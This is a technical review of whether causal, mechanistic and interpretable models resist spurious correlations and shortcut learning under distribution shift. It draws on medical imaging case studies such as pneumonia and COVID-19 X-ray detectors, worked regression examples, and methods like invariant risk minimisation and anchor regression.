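# Do theory-grounded interpretable models resist spurious correlations in high-stakes prediction?

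## What the claim says and what the terms mean

A prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as an illness or a flood, from records of past cases. In training, it learns whatever patterns in those records help it predict. Some come from the disease or the river, but others come from the place where people collected the data, and a model that depends on those can pass its tests and then fail elsewhere. A common proposal for preventing this is to build into the model what is already known about how the outcome comes about, and to keep the model open to inspection.

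### A pneumonia detector and three hospital systems

In a well-known example of the problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

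The team trained a deep neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together and measured it by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. It also did much worse within each training source, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so a good part of the 0.931 must have come from telling the two sources apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the image, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

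The team trained a second network to identify the hospital from the image, and it recognised 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes the case as one of networks that rely on the tokens instead of the signs of disease. That goes further than the evidence, because the team traced the influence of the tokens in the network that identified hospitals, not in the pneumonia detector.

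An experiment in the same study gives better evidence about the detector. The team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and the team changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an even split, the detector scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This gap widened as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each Indiana figure is imprecise, but the pattern also appeared when the team concentrated the cases at NIH instead.

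### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A *spurious correlation* is an association that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold in other settings where the model may be used. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to rely on. In the X-ray study, the link between hospital and pneumonia was a spurious correlation, and it became a shortcut once the detector relied on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

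Training does nothing to discourage a model from relying on spurious correlations. The usual explanation, given by Ye and colleagues, is that training lowers the average error over all the examples, so if an incidental attribute goes along with the label and is easier to learn than the real signs, the model will favour the attribute. Often, many different models also fit the training data about equally well. Only some of them carry over to new places, and small details such as the random starting point can decide which one training produces.

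In statistics, "spurious correlation" often means a correlation without causation. The definition here depends on whether the correlation is stable, so a feature can be a non-spurious predictor without causing the outcome. A *causal feature* is an input that experts believe influences the outcome, and an *anti-causal feature* is an input that the outcome influences. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so shrinkage on a scan is an anti-causal feature. It does not cause the disease, but it may be a dependable sign of it in every hospital.

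Stability also depends on where the model will be used. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect tubes instead of collapsed lungs. Such a network might do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet.

### How the data can change

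*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the resulting loss of performance into parts. Write P for the training data and Q for the new data. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on cases with inputs x in the training setting, and R_Q(x) the same in the new setting. Let S be a mix of inputs that are reasonably common in both. The rise in error is then

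$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term measures how much worse the model does because the new place has a larger share of the cases it already found hard. The middle term compares the same inputs in both places, so it measures the effect of a change in the relation between input and outcome. The last term measures how much worse the model does because some inputs were rare or absent in training.

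Their worked example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already inaccurate in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the old data could help. Or people with the same demographics may have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case the model needs new labelled data or better inputs. Or Maryland may have groups of people who were rare in the West Virginia data, in which case those groups need to be surveyed.

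A spurious correlation reduces performance mostly through the middle term, when an input no longer predicts the outcome as it did in training. The last term also matters, because a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on its form, and equations may extrapolate better than a flexible curve. A loss from the first term doesn't indicate a shortcut, because any model does worse when hard cases become more common.

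When a model moves from one hospital to another, these changes happen together. Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine*, list the sources of change in medical imaging as different patients, different scanners or sites, and different people assigning the labels. The pneumonia study had all three. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The equipment left site-specific marks on the images. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. An average drop in performance can also hide which patients are most affected, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method that separates changes in the inputs from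 changes in the outcome and then searches for the subgroups where performance fell most.

### Five ways of putting theory into a model

A *theory-grounded model* has inputs, structure or equations determined partly by knowledge of how the outcome comes about. It is usually compared with a *black-box model*, a flexible model, such as a deep network or a large tree ensemble, whose workings nobody can read directly.

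The most thorough approach is a *mechanistic model*, written as equations for the process that produces the outcome. For diabetes, the equations can describe how glucose enters the blood after a meal, how insulin speeds its removal and how quickly insulin clears. Only a few rates for each patient then come from the data. However, Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, warn that although the equations rest on biochemistry, parameters fitted to observational data may still reflect relationships specific to one environment.

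Often part of the process is too complicated or poorly understood to write as equations. A *hybrid model* keeps the equations and uses a learned component to supply the missing parts or parameters. In the diabetes case, a neural network might use a patient's sensor readings to estimate how strongly the patient responds to insulin, then pass that number to the glucose equations.

In *causal feature selection*, theory guides the choice of inputs, and the model that uses them can be of any kind. Sanchez and colleagues draw a causal diagram for Alzheimer's disease in which age affects both the disease and the shape of the brain, and the disease also affects the shape of the brain. Strict selection would keep only the causes of the disease, so it would keep age and drop the brain scan, which would make diagnosis worse. Sanchez and colleagues instead keep the scan and take age into account, because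 a classifier that relies on brain shrinkage alone may misjudge younger patients with the disease and healthy older people.

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named human concepts and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. For knee arthritis, it might score an X-ray for bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then predict severity from those scores. A scanner mark is not one of the concepts, so the hope is that it won't affect the prediction. This works only if the first stage measures the concepts themselves, and a network can learn a shortcut for "bone spur" as easily as for "arthritis".

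Finally, a *generalised additive model* adds up one readable curve per input. A model of the risk of death from pneumonia could have one curve for age and another for blood pressure. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) recommend this form for large collections of medical records in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Adding up curves involves little medical theory, but the modeller can add more by constraining their shapes, for example by requiring that the predicted risk never falls with age.

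### Readable, simple and theory-grounded

These five families are often grouped together as "interpretable" models, but the question of this report requires distinguishing three properties. An *interpretable* model is one whose workings a person can read without a second model to explain it. A *simple* model has few inputs or rules. A *theory-grounded* model contains knowledge about the outcome. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

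The simplest and most readable model in the pneumonia study was the rule that ranked X-rays by hospital, and it used nothing but the spurious correlation. A person can also read every weight in a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, turned into a probability), but if the inputs are whatever the database happened to contain, no theory went into those weights. A hybrid model, by contrast, may have sound physiology in its equations but also contain a neural network that nobody can read.

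Simplicity is also different from readability. Rudin and colleagues don't equate interpretability with sparsity, which means using few inputs or rules. They ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

The confusion comes from a broad definition of "interpretable". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines an interpretable model as one constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the field, such as monotonicity, causality or physical law. Under that definition, a list of three rules and a set of physiological equations are both interpretable. The definition is adequate for arguing against black boxes, but it is less helpful for finding out what makes a model robust, because evidence that the equations are robust then counts as evidence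 that the list of rules is too.

### The claim as its proponents make it

The plainest statement of the claim comes from a survey, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022). Petersen and colleagues write that spurious correlations seldom cause trouble for a white-box model (one whose structure is open to view), so long as that structure draws on prior knowledge of which factors matter and which do not. Deep networks, they argue, have so many parameters and so little prior knowledge that they can capture every statistical peculiarity of the training data. The condition about prior knowledge is easy to leave out when repeating the claim, but without it the claim would also cover the rule that ranked X-rays by hospital. Petersen and colleagues cite no experiment for the claim, and elsewhere they write more cautiously that a simple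 structure may in some cases make a model more robust, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

Advocates of causal models make a related promise. Mesinovic and colleagues argue that medical AI fails in new institutions partly because it relies on statistical associations, and they hope that causal methods will learn mechanisms that stay the same from one hospital to the next. They also warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without evidence to support it.

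Rudin objects to the common practice of fitting a second model to explain a black box that makes important decisions, because the explanation cannot be fully faithful. If it were, it could replace the original. Rudin also argues that accuracy does not require a black box. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, and a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the results and reprocess the data improved it significantly.

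Rudin writes that with an interpretable or even an explainable model, the pneumonia detector's "issue would never have gone unnoticed". This claim is about people noticing a shortcut, and it could hold even if the model had learned the shortcut as thoroughly as any deep network. Whether people would notice depends on the form the shortcut takes. A weight attached to "portable scanner" would stand out, but faint differences in image processing, spread over most of the picture, would be harder to notice because they have no name that a reader could recognise.

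### What would count for or against it

To test the claim that theory prevents shortcuts, both kinds of model must be trained on the same data and then compared in a setting where a spurious correlation no longer holds. One way to do this is *external validation*, which tests a finished model on data from a place or organisation that supplied none of its training data. The usual measure is the *shift gap*, performance in the new domain minus performance in the training domain. For the pneumonia detector trained on both hospitals, the gap was 0.815 − 0.931, or −0.116.

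The gap alone can mislead, because a model that gives every patient the same risk has a gap of zero but is useless. In the same study, a detector trained only on NIH X-rays scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, a gap of −0.025, but the detector with the large gap scored higher in Indiana. So a theory-grounded model supports the claim if its score drops less than its rival's and it predicts at least as well in the new place. If black boxes consistently predict as well as or better than such models in new places, across many tasks and in cases where a spurious correlation is known to have broken down, the claim is wrong as a general rule.

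The comparison also has to separate the effects of theory and simplicity. If a small logistic regression on convenient inputs resists spurious correlations as well as the physiological equations do, the resistance comes from having few parameters. Testing Rudin's claim requires a different experiment, with human participants. For the claim to hold, they would have to find shortcuts more often when reading an interpretable model than when reading explanations of a black box, and know what to do about the shortcuts they find.

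## When theory predicts that a mechanism-based model will win

The case for theory-grounded models rests mainly on *invariance*, the idea that if the process that produces an outcome is the same everywhere, a model of that process should work everywhere. Statisticians have proved a narrower claim, that such a model does best in the worst case. When conditions change only mildly, a model that uses every available correlation may predict better.

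### The invariance argument

Suppose an outcome depends on its direct causes through a fixed rule, plus random noise that is independent of those causes. A hospital then admits older patients, buys a new scanner or orders different tests. As long as nothing alters the rule or the noise, patients with the same values of the direct causes have the same chance of each outcome as before, so a model that has learned the rule will make the same average error on them as it did in training.

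Bühlmann (2018) states this as a proposition with a two-line proof in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* and traces the idea to 1943 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The proposition requires that the change not act directly on the outcome and not alter the mechanism between causes and outcome. The middle term in the decomposition by Cai and colleagues is then zero. A different mix of patients can still change the average error, but the average squared error stays the same if the noise has the same spread for everyone.

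Direct causes have a stable relation to the outcome, but a stable relation does not prove that a feature is a cause. An effect of the outcome, such as brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease, may also have a stable relation to it, at least while the disease remains about as common.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the stronger result that advocates of causal models rely on. Let $f_\theta$ be a prediction function with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the penalty for a wrong prediction. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution that someone could create by setting the inputs to any values at all while leaving the outcome's mechanism alone. Then the parameters of the true causal mechanism satisfy

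$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

In words, take each candidate model, find the setting in which it does worst, and choose the candidate whose worst result is least bad. That candidate is the causal one. If the new domain belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(Y,f_{\theta_{\text{causal}}}(X))\big]\ \le\ \min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

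So the causal model's maximum error is bounded, and no other model has a lower maximum. This is called a *minimax* guarantee. Another model could still be more accurate in every hospital that ever uses it. The guarantee also depends on which variables can change and by how much. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the causal function is the unique minimax solution when it is linear and interventions of any strength can affect every variable except the outcome.

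### A worked example

Let y be the severity of a patient's illness, x a measured cause of it, and r the number of blood tests that doctors order, each expressed as a distance from its average. Suppose that

$$y=x+e,\qquad r=s\,y+v$$

where x, e and v are independent and have variance 1. The number s describes hospital policy. At s = 1, doctors order more tests for sicker patients. At s = 0, the number of tests has nothing to do with severity. A negative s would mean fewer recorded tests for sicker patients, which could happen if the sickest go straight to a unit that keeps its orders in another system.

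Train a model at s = 1. Once x is known, the only unknown part of y is e, and r − x equals e + v. Because e and v have the same variance, the best linear guess for e is half of that sum. The best predictor is therefore x + (r − x)/2, or (x + r)/2. In a hospital with policy s, its error is

$$y-\frac{x+r}{2}=\frac{1-s}{2}\,x+\frac{2-s}{2}\,e-\frac{1}{2}\,v$$

and its mean squared error is

$$\frac{(1-s)^2+(2-s)^2+1}{4}=\frac{s^2-3s+3}{2}$$

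The causal predictor uses x alone. Its error is always e, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever the policy.

| Policy s | Error using x and r | Error using x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |

The two models are equally accurate when s² − 3s + 1 = 0, which gives s = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. The model with the blood tests is more accurate between those values, and the causal model is more accurate outside them. Starting from s = 1, the link between severity and testing has to weaken by more than 60% before the causal model becomes more accurate.

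At s = 0.5, the larger model's error has risen by three-quarters, while the causal model's has not changed. Someone who compared only the shift gaps would choose the causal model, even though it is still less accurate.

This example also shows the minimax result. A predictor ax + br has mean squared error (1 − a − bs)² + (1 − bs)² + b². If b is not zero, this error grows without limit as s moves away from zero in either direction. Only predictors that ignore r have a finite worst-case error, and the best of them is x itself. However, r is still informative at s = −1, and a model retrained there would get its error back down to 0.5. Retraining can therefore do better than a causal model if someone can collect new labelled data.

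*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar simulation. Linear regression on all the inputs predicted better than regression on the causal input alone when the relation between the non-causal inputs and the outcome stayed the same, but worse when that relation reversed sign.

### What the argument requires

The argument requires the inputs to include every direct cause of the outcome, and few databases record them all. Suppose smoking influences both exercise and heart disease but was not recorded. A model will then use exercise partly as a sign of smoking, and the link between exercise and smoking may differ elsewhere. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) notes that the invariance property fails when a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. If the hidden variable also changes the effect of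 the legitimate inputs, the relation between those inputs and the outcome may differ in each domain. In that case, according to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), it is impossible to learn a rule that transfers.

Even knowing the true causal effect may not improve predictions. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example in which the true effect of X on Y is 1 and a hidden variable influences both. When they shifted the hidden variable, predicting with the true effect gave larger errors than ordinary regression at every size of shift. Ordinary regression did better because it used X partly as a sign of the hidden variable.

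The mechanism must also stay the same. A new treatment changes how many patients die at a given level of severity, so a model of the old mechanism becomes wrong even though all its inputs are causes. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to hold universally. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

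The model must also have the right functional form. The guarantee holds only for the true function, and large changes in the inputs take a model outside the range where it was fitted. If a drug's effect rises with the dose and then levels off, a straight line fitted to low doses will be badly wrong at high ones, even though the dose is a cause. Causal feature selection identifies the inputs, but the model must still learn the function's shape from the data. Mechanistic equations also specify the shape, which helps only if the shape is correct.

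Finally, the inputs must be measured well. In the worked example, suppose the hospital records x with added noise of variance 1. The best predictor from this reading alone is half the reading, and its error is 1.5 instead of 1. The error now also depends on the variance of x. In a hospital where the true x has variance 4, the same predictor has an error of 2.25, although the mechanism is unchanged.

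Changes in measurement also call for a different remedy. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the new data contain extra independent noise in the inputs, the best protection is a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Shrinkage is a form of simplicity that requires no causal knowledge.

Even if all these requirements hold, the causal model predicts better only where the other inputs have become unreliable enough. Machlanski and colleagues stress that many non-causal relations may be stable across the places a study covers. Nastl and Hardt describe an extreme scenario in which domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, so the most accurate possible classifier in one domain is the most accurate in all of them. They doubt that real tabular data often meet the assumptions of the theorem favoring causal models, since models with all the inputs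 predicted at least as well as causal ones on each of their 16 tasks.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

In the worked example, leaving out the blood tests makes predictions less accurate in the training hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of conflict a structural failure. They cite a skin cancer network that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information that was not in the rest of the image, in which case the most accurate model for that dataset had to use it.

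*Underspecification* is a different problem, in which many models do equally well in the training setting but only some of them also do well in new places. This is a second argument for theory, because theory can rule out the bad candidates without reducing accuracy.

In a hospital example similar to the blood tests above, D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests. Most patients have a routine test in the morning, but those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times, often measuring fewer things. The time and content of a test therefore partly reflect how staff work.

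The team trained 15 versions of the network, using three designs and five random starting points for each. All scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a normalised measure of precision and recall. The team then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed all the blood tests outside the basic panel. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random starting point changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. A version trained without the timestamps did equally well on the ordinary test data, so the network didn't need them to perform well there. The team acknowledges that these signals aren't purely administrative, because kidney function also varies over the day.

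Neither equations nor simplicity removes the problem. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with the standard equations for an epidemic, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{I}{N}S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{I}{N}S-\frac{I}{D},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{I}{D}$$

Here S, I and R are the numbers in each group, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D values that fit the early data but gave peaks differing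 by orders of magnitude, even though the model used the same equations that had generated the data. More theory can determine which values are right, because studies of patients can measure D and studies of social contact can inform β.

In their genetic example, they built 1,000 plain linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using different representatives from groups of variants that people tend to inherit together. The models performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A person could read every weight in these models and still not know which would transfer.

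### The cost of wrong theory

A constraint helps only if it is roughly right. In the worked example without the blood tests, a modeller might believe that each unit of x adds only half a unit to y. Fixing the coefficient at 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1 + 0.25 × Var(x), which is 1.25 in the training hospital. The error stays the same even with a million patients, because the coefficient is not estimated from the data.

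An ordinary regression with 200 inputs, of which only x matters, also has an expected error of about 1.25 when trained on 1,000 patients, because it must estimate 200 coefficients from limited data. With 10,000 patients, its error falls to about 1.02. Theory therefore helps most when data are scarce, and a model based on a mistaken theory performs worse relative to the regression as data accumulate.

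A shift can increase the error caused by the wrong coefficient. In a hospital where x has variance 4, the model with that coefficient has an error of 2. Hybrid models can reduce this error by letting a learned component compensate for faulty equations, but the same component may also override correct ones.

### Learning the stable relations from several hospitals

If experts do not know which relations are stable, a computer might find them by comparing data from different hospitals. Bühlmann describes an early method, *invariant causal prediction*, which tests whether each possible set of inputs has the same relation to the outcome in all the training domains. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every set that passes. With a chosen level of confidence, all of those inputs are direct causes.

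Because of this caution, the method often returns very few inputs. If two hospitals differ only in their testing policy s, the set containing x passes, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of y is the same in both hospitals. The two sets share no inputs, so the method returns nothing. It can identify x as a cause only if the hospitals also differ in x.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant for images and other data in which the causes are not separate columns. It learns a function Φ that turns raw inputs into features, along with a set of weights β that turns the features into a prediction. With $\mathcal{R}^e$ for the average error in domain e, the objective is

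$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}\mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires the same weights to be optimal in every training domain. A feature whose relation to the outcome varies across domains should fail it, since the feature's optimal weight would differ between them. In practice, the method replaces the condition with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the optimum in any domain.

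In the worked example, IRM can fail when the two training hospitals have s = 1 and s = 0.5 and y is predicted from the blood tests alone. The best weight on r is 2s/(2s² + 1), which is 2/3 in both hospitals. The predictor 2r/3 therefore satisfies the condition, and its average error over the two hospitals is 1, the same as the causal predictor's, so IRM's objective does not favor x. At s = −1, however, the error of 2r/3 is 6. Adding a third training hospital with a different policy would rule out 2r/3, because the best weight on r there would not be 2/3.

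Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that such failures are general. They assume unlimited data from each domain and a two-class problem in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between domains. If the raw data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor only when there are more training domains than varying features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's condition with a lower training error, so IRM selects it. The exact number of domains needed depends on the set-up, and the regression example needs three hospitals for one marker. An X-ray may contain hundreds of site-specific traces, and studies seldom include that many hospitals.

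For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when a case resembles those in a training domain and all the features otherwise. Nearly every training case meets that condition, so the penalty is tiny and the predictor looks invariant. In a sufficiently different domain, the predictor uses all the features for nearly every case and behaves like one from ordinary training. If the varying correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero.

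Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which cases are sampled.

These failures strengthen the case for using expert knowledge where it exists. Someone who knows that r reflects a hospital's ordering policy can leave it out of the model, even with data from only one hospital.

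### Anchor regression and mild shifts

Full protection against any change is expensive when changes are usually modest. *Anchor regression*, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, protects against shifts up to a chosen size. It needs an "anchor" A, a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital or the batch a record came from. Let $P_A$ pick out the part of the prediction error that A can explain, which for hospitals is each hospital's average error. The coefficients are

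$$b^{\gamma}=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]$$

where Id leaves the error unchanged, so the first term contains whatever A does not explain. With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between hospitals. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the causal coefficients, provided that A affects the outcome only through the inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity being minimised equals the worst-case error over a limited set of shifts. The directions are those in which the anchor moved the training data, and γ sets the maximum size.

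In their main example, A is either 1 or −1 and a hidden variable H influences both X and Y, with X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise. All the noise terms and H have variance 1. The true effect of X is 1, ordinary regression estimates 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. If a fixed shift in X then replaces A, the equations imply these mean squared errors:

| Shift in X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | True causal effect |
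|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.29 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Of the three, ordinary regression is best for shifts up to about 1.5, anchor regression for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal effect for larger shifts. Choosing γ therefore requires guessing how large future shifts will be.

The guarantee covers only shifts that add something to a variable. It doesn't cover a change in the blood-testing policy s, which alters the slope between severity and testing but not the averages. In that example every linear predictor has an average error of zero in every hospital, so the anchor penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the same answer as ordinary regression.

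## How generalisation is tested and what each test can show

In theory, leaving out an unreliable input helps only where its relation to the outcome has weakened greatly. Testing whether a model resists spurious correlations therefore requires data in which a correlation has broken down. Researchers use seven main designs, which range in severity from testing a model on more patients from the same records to deliberately reversing a correlation.

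### Random splits and later records

In a *random hold-out*, researchers set aside some of the records, perhaps a fifth, and train the model on the rest. A good score on the reserved records shows that the model learned patterns that extend beyond its training cases. It doesn't show whether those patterns are shortcuts, because both sets of records reflect the same scanners, wards and ordering habits. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with different splits, has the same weakness. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that any bias in how a hospital collects its data will be spread equally over all the splits.

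A stricter version of the test trains the model on earlier records and tests it on later ones. A pass shows that the model stayed accurate despite whatever changed at that hospital in between, such as a new scanner or new staff. But the hospital may have changed very little, and a model can keep relying on local habits for as long as they last. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a new treatment can alter the mechanism and make even a model that uses no shortcuts less accurate.

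### External validation and the COVID-19 detectors

If a model still predicts well in external validation, at hospitals it wasn't trained on, its performance doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the training hospitals. It may still depend on a shortcut that both groups of hospitals share.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed both the value of external validation and this limitation. Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

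DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this situation. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 positive ones, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications. The second was meant to be fairer because both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection covering several hospitals. The team trained the same type of network on each dataset and tested each network on both.

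| Training data | AUROC on new X-rays from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and publication figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first network lost about 47% of its advantage over guessing, and the second about 60%. Using images from a single region did not remove the problem.

The team then tested other explanations for the gap. Images from publications may show unusually obvious disease, so the team relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained. It was also no smaller for an older, simpler network or for a logistic regression on 1,024 image features. The regression was not interpretable, because its features came from a deep network, but the result suggests that simplicity alone does not protect a model from spurious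 correlations.

They also edited images to find out what the detectors used. In one pair of images, they swapped the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a drop in AUROC, though it comes from individual images.

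External validation would have exposed the reliance on these letters, since their style differed between collections, but it could have missed other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks scored at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. If men were more often positive in both collections, recognising men could raise a detector's score in both, and external validation would not reveal the shortcut. The advantage would disappear in a hospital where men and women had equal infection rates.

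DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease. They did not measure how much of the rest came from shared shortcuts.

### Estimating the drop without external data

Often no second hospital will share its records. Ong Ly and colleagues propose using the training hospital's data alone to estimate how well a model would score at another hospital. Their method is for images, recordings and text, in which most of the meaning depends on how the parts are arranged.

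They train one model normally and another on scrambled data. For an X-ray, they put all the pixels in random order, so the lungs disappear but the proportions of dark and bright pixels stay the same. They scramble heart recordings in time, and scramble text by mixing up the words and the letters within them. No expert can read the result, so if a model still predicts the diagnosis, they attribute its success to differences in how the hospital collected the data. The estimate is

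$$P_{\text{est}}=P_{\text{source}}-P_{\text{shuffled}}+0.5$$

where each P is an AUROC and 0.5 is the score of a guess. For example, a model for scarring lung disease on CT scans scored 0.95 normally, and its scrambled counterpart scored 0.85. The estimate is 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60, and the model's actual score on scans from a separate hospital department was 0.66.

The team tested the method on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients in total. These are seven of their 11 comparisons:

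| Training data and task | Same source | Scrambled | Estimate | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford chest X-rays, tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Scarring lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart disorders on electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
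| Abnormal lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Readmission from discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

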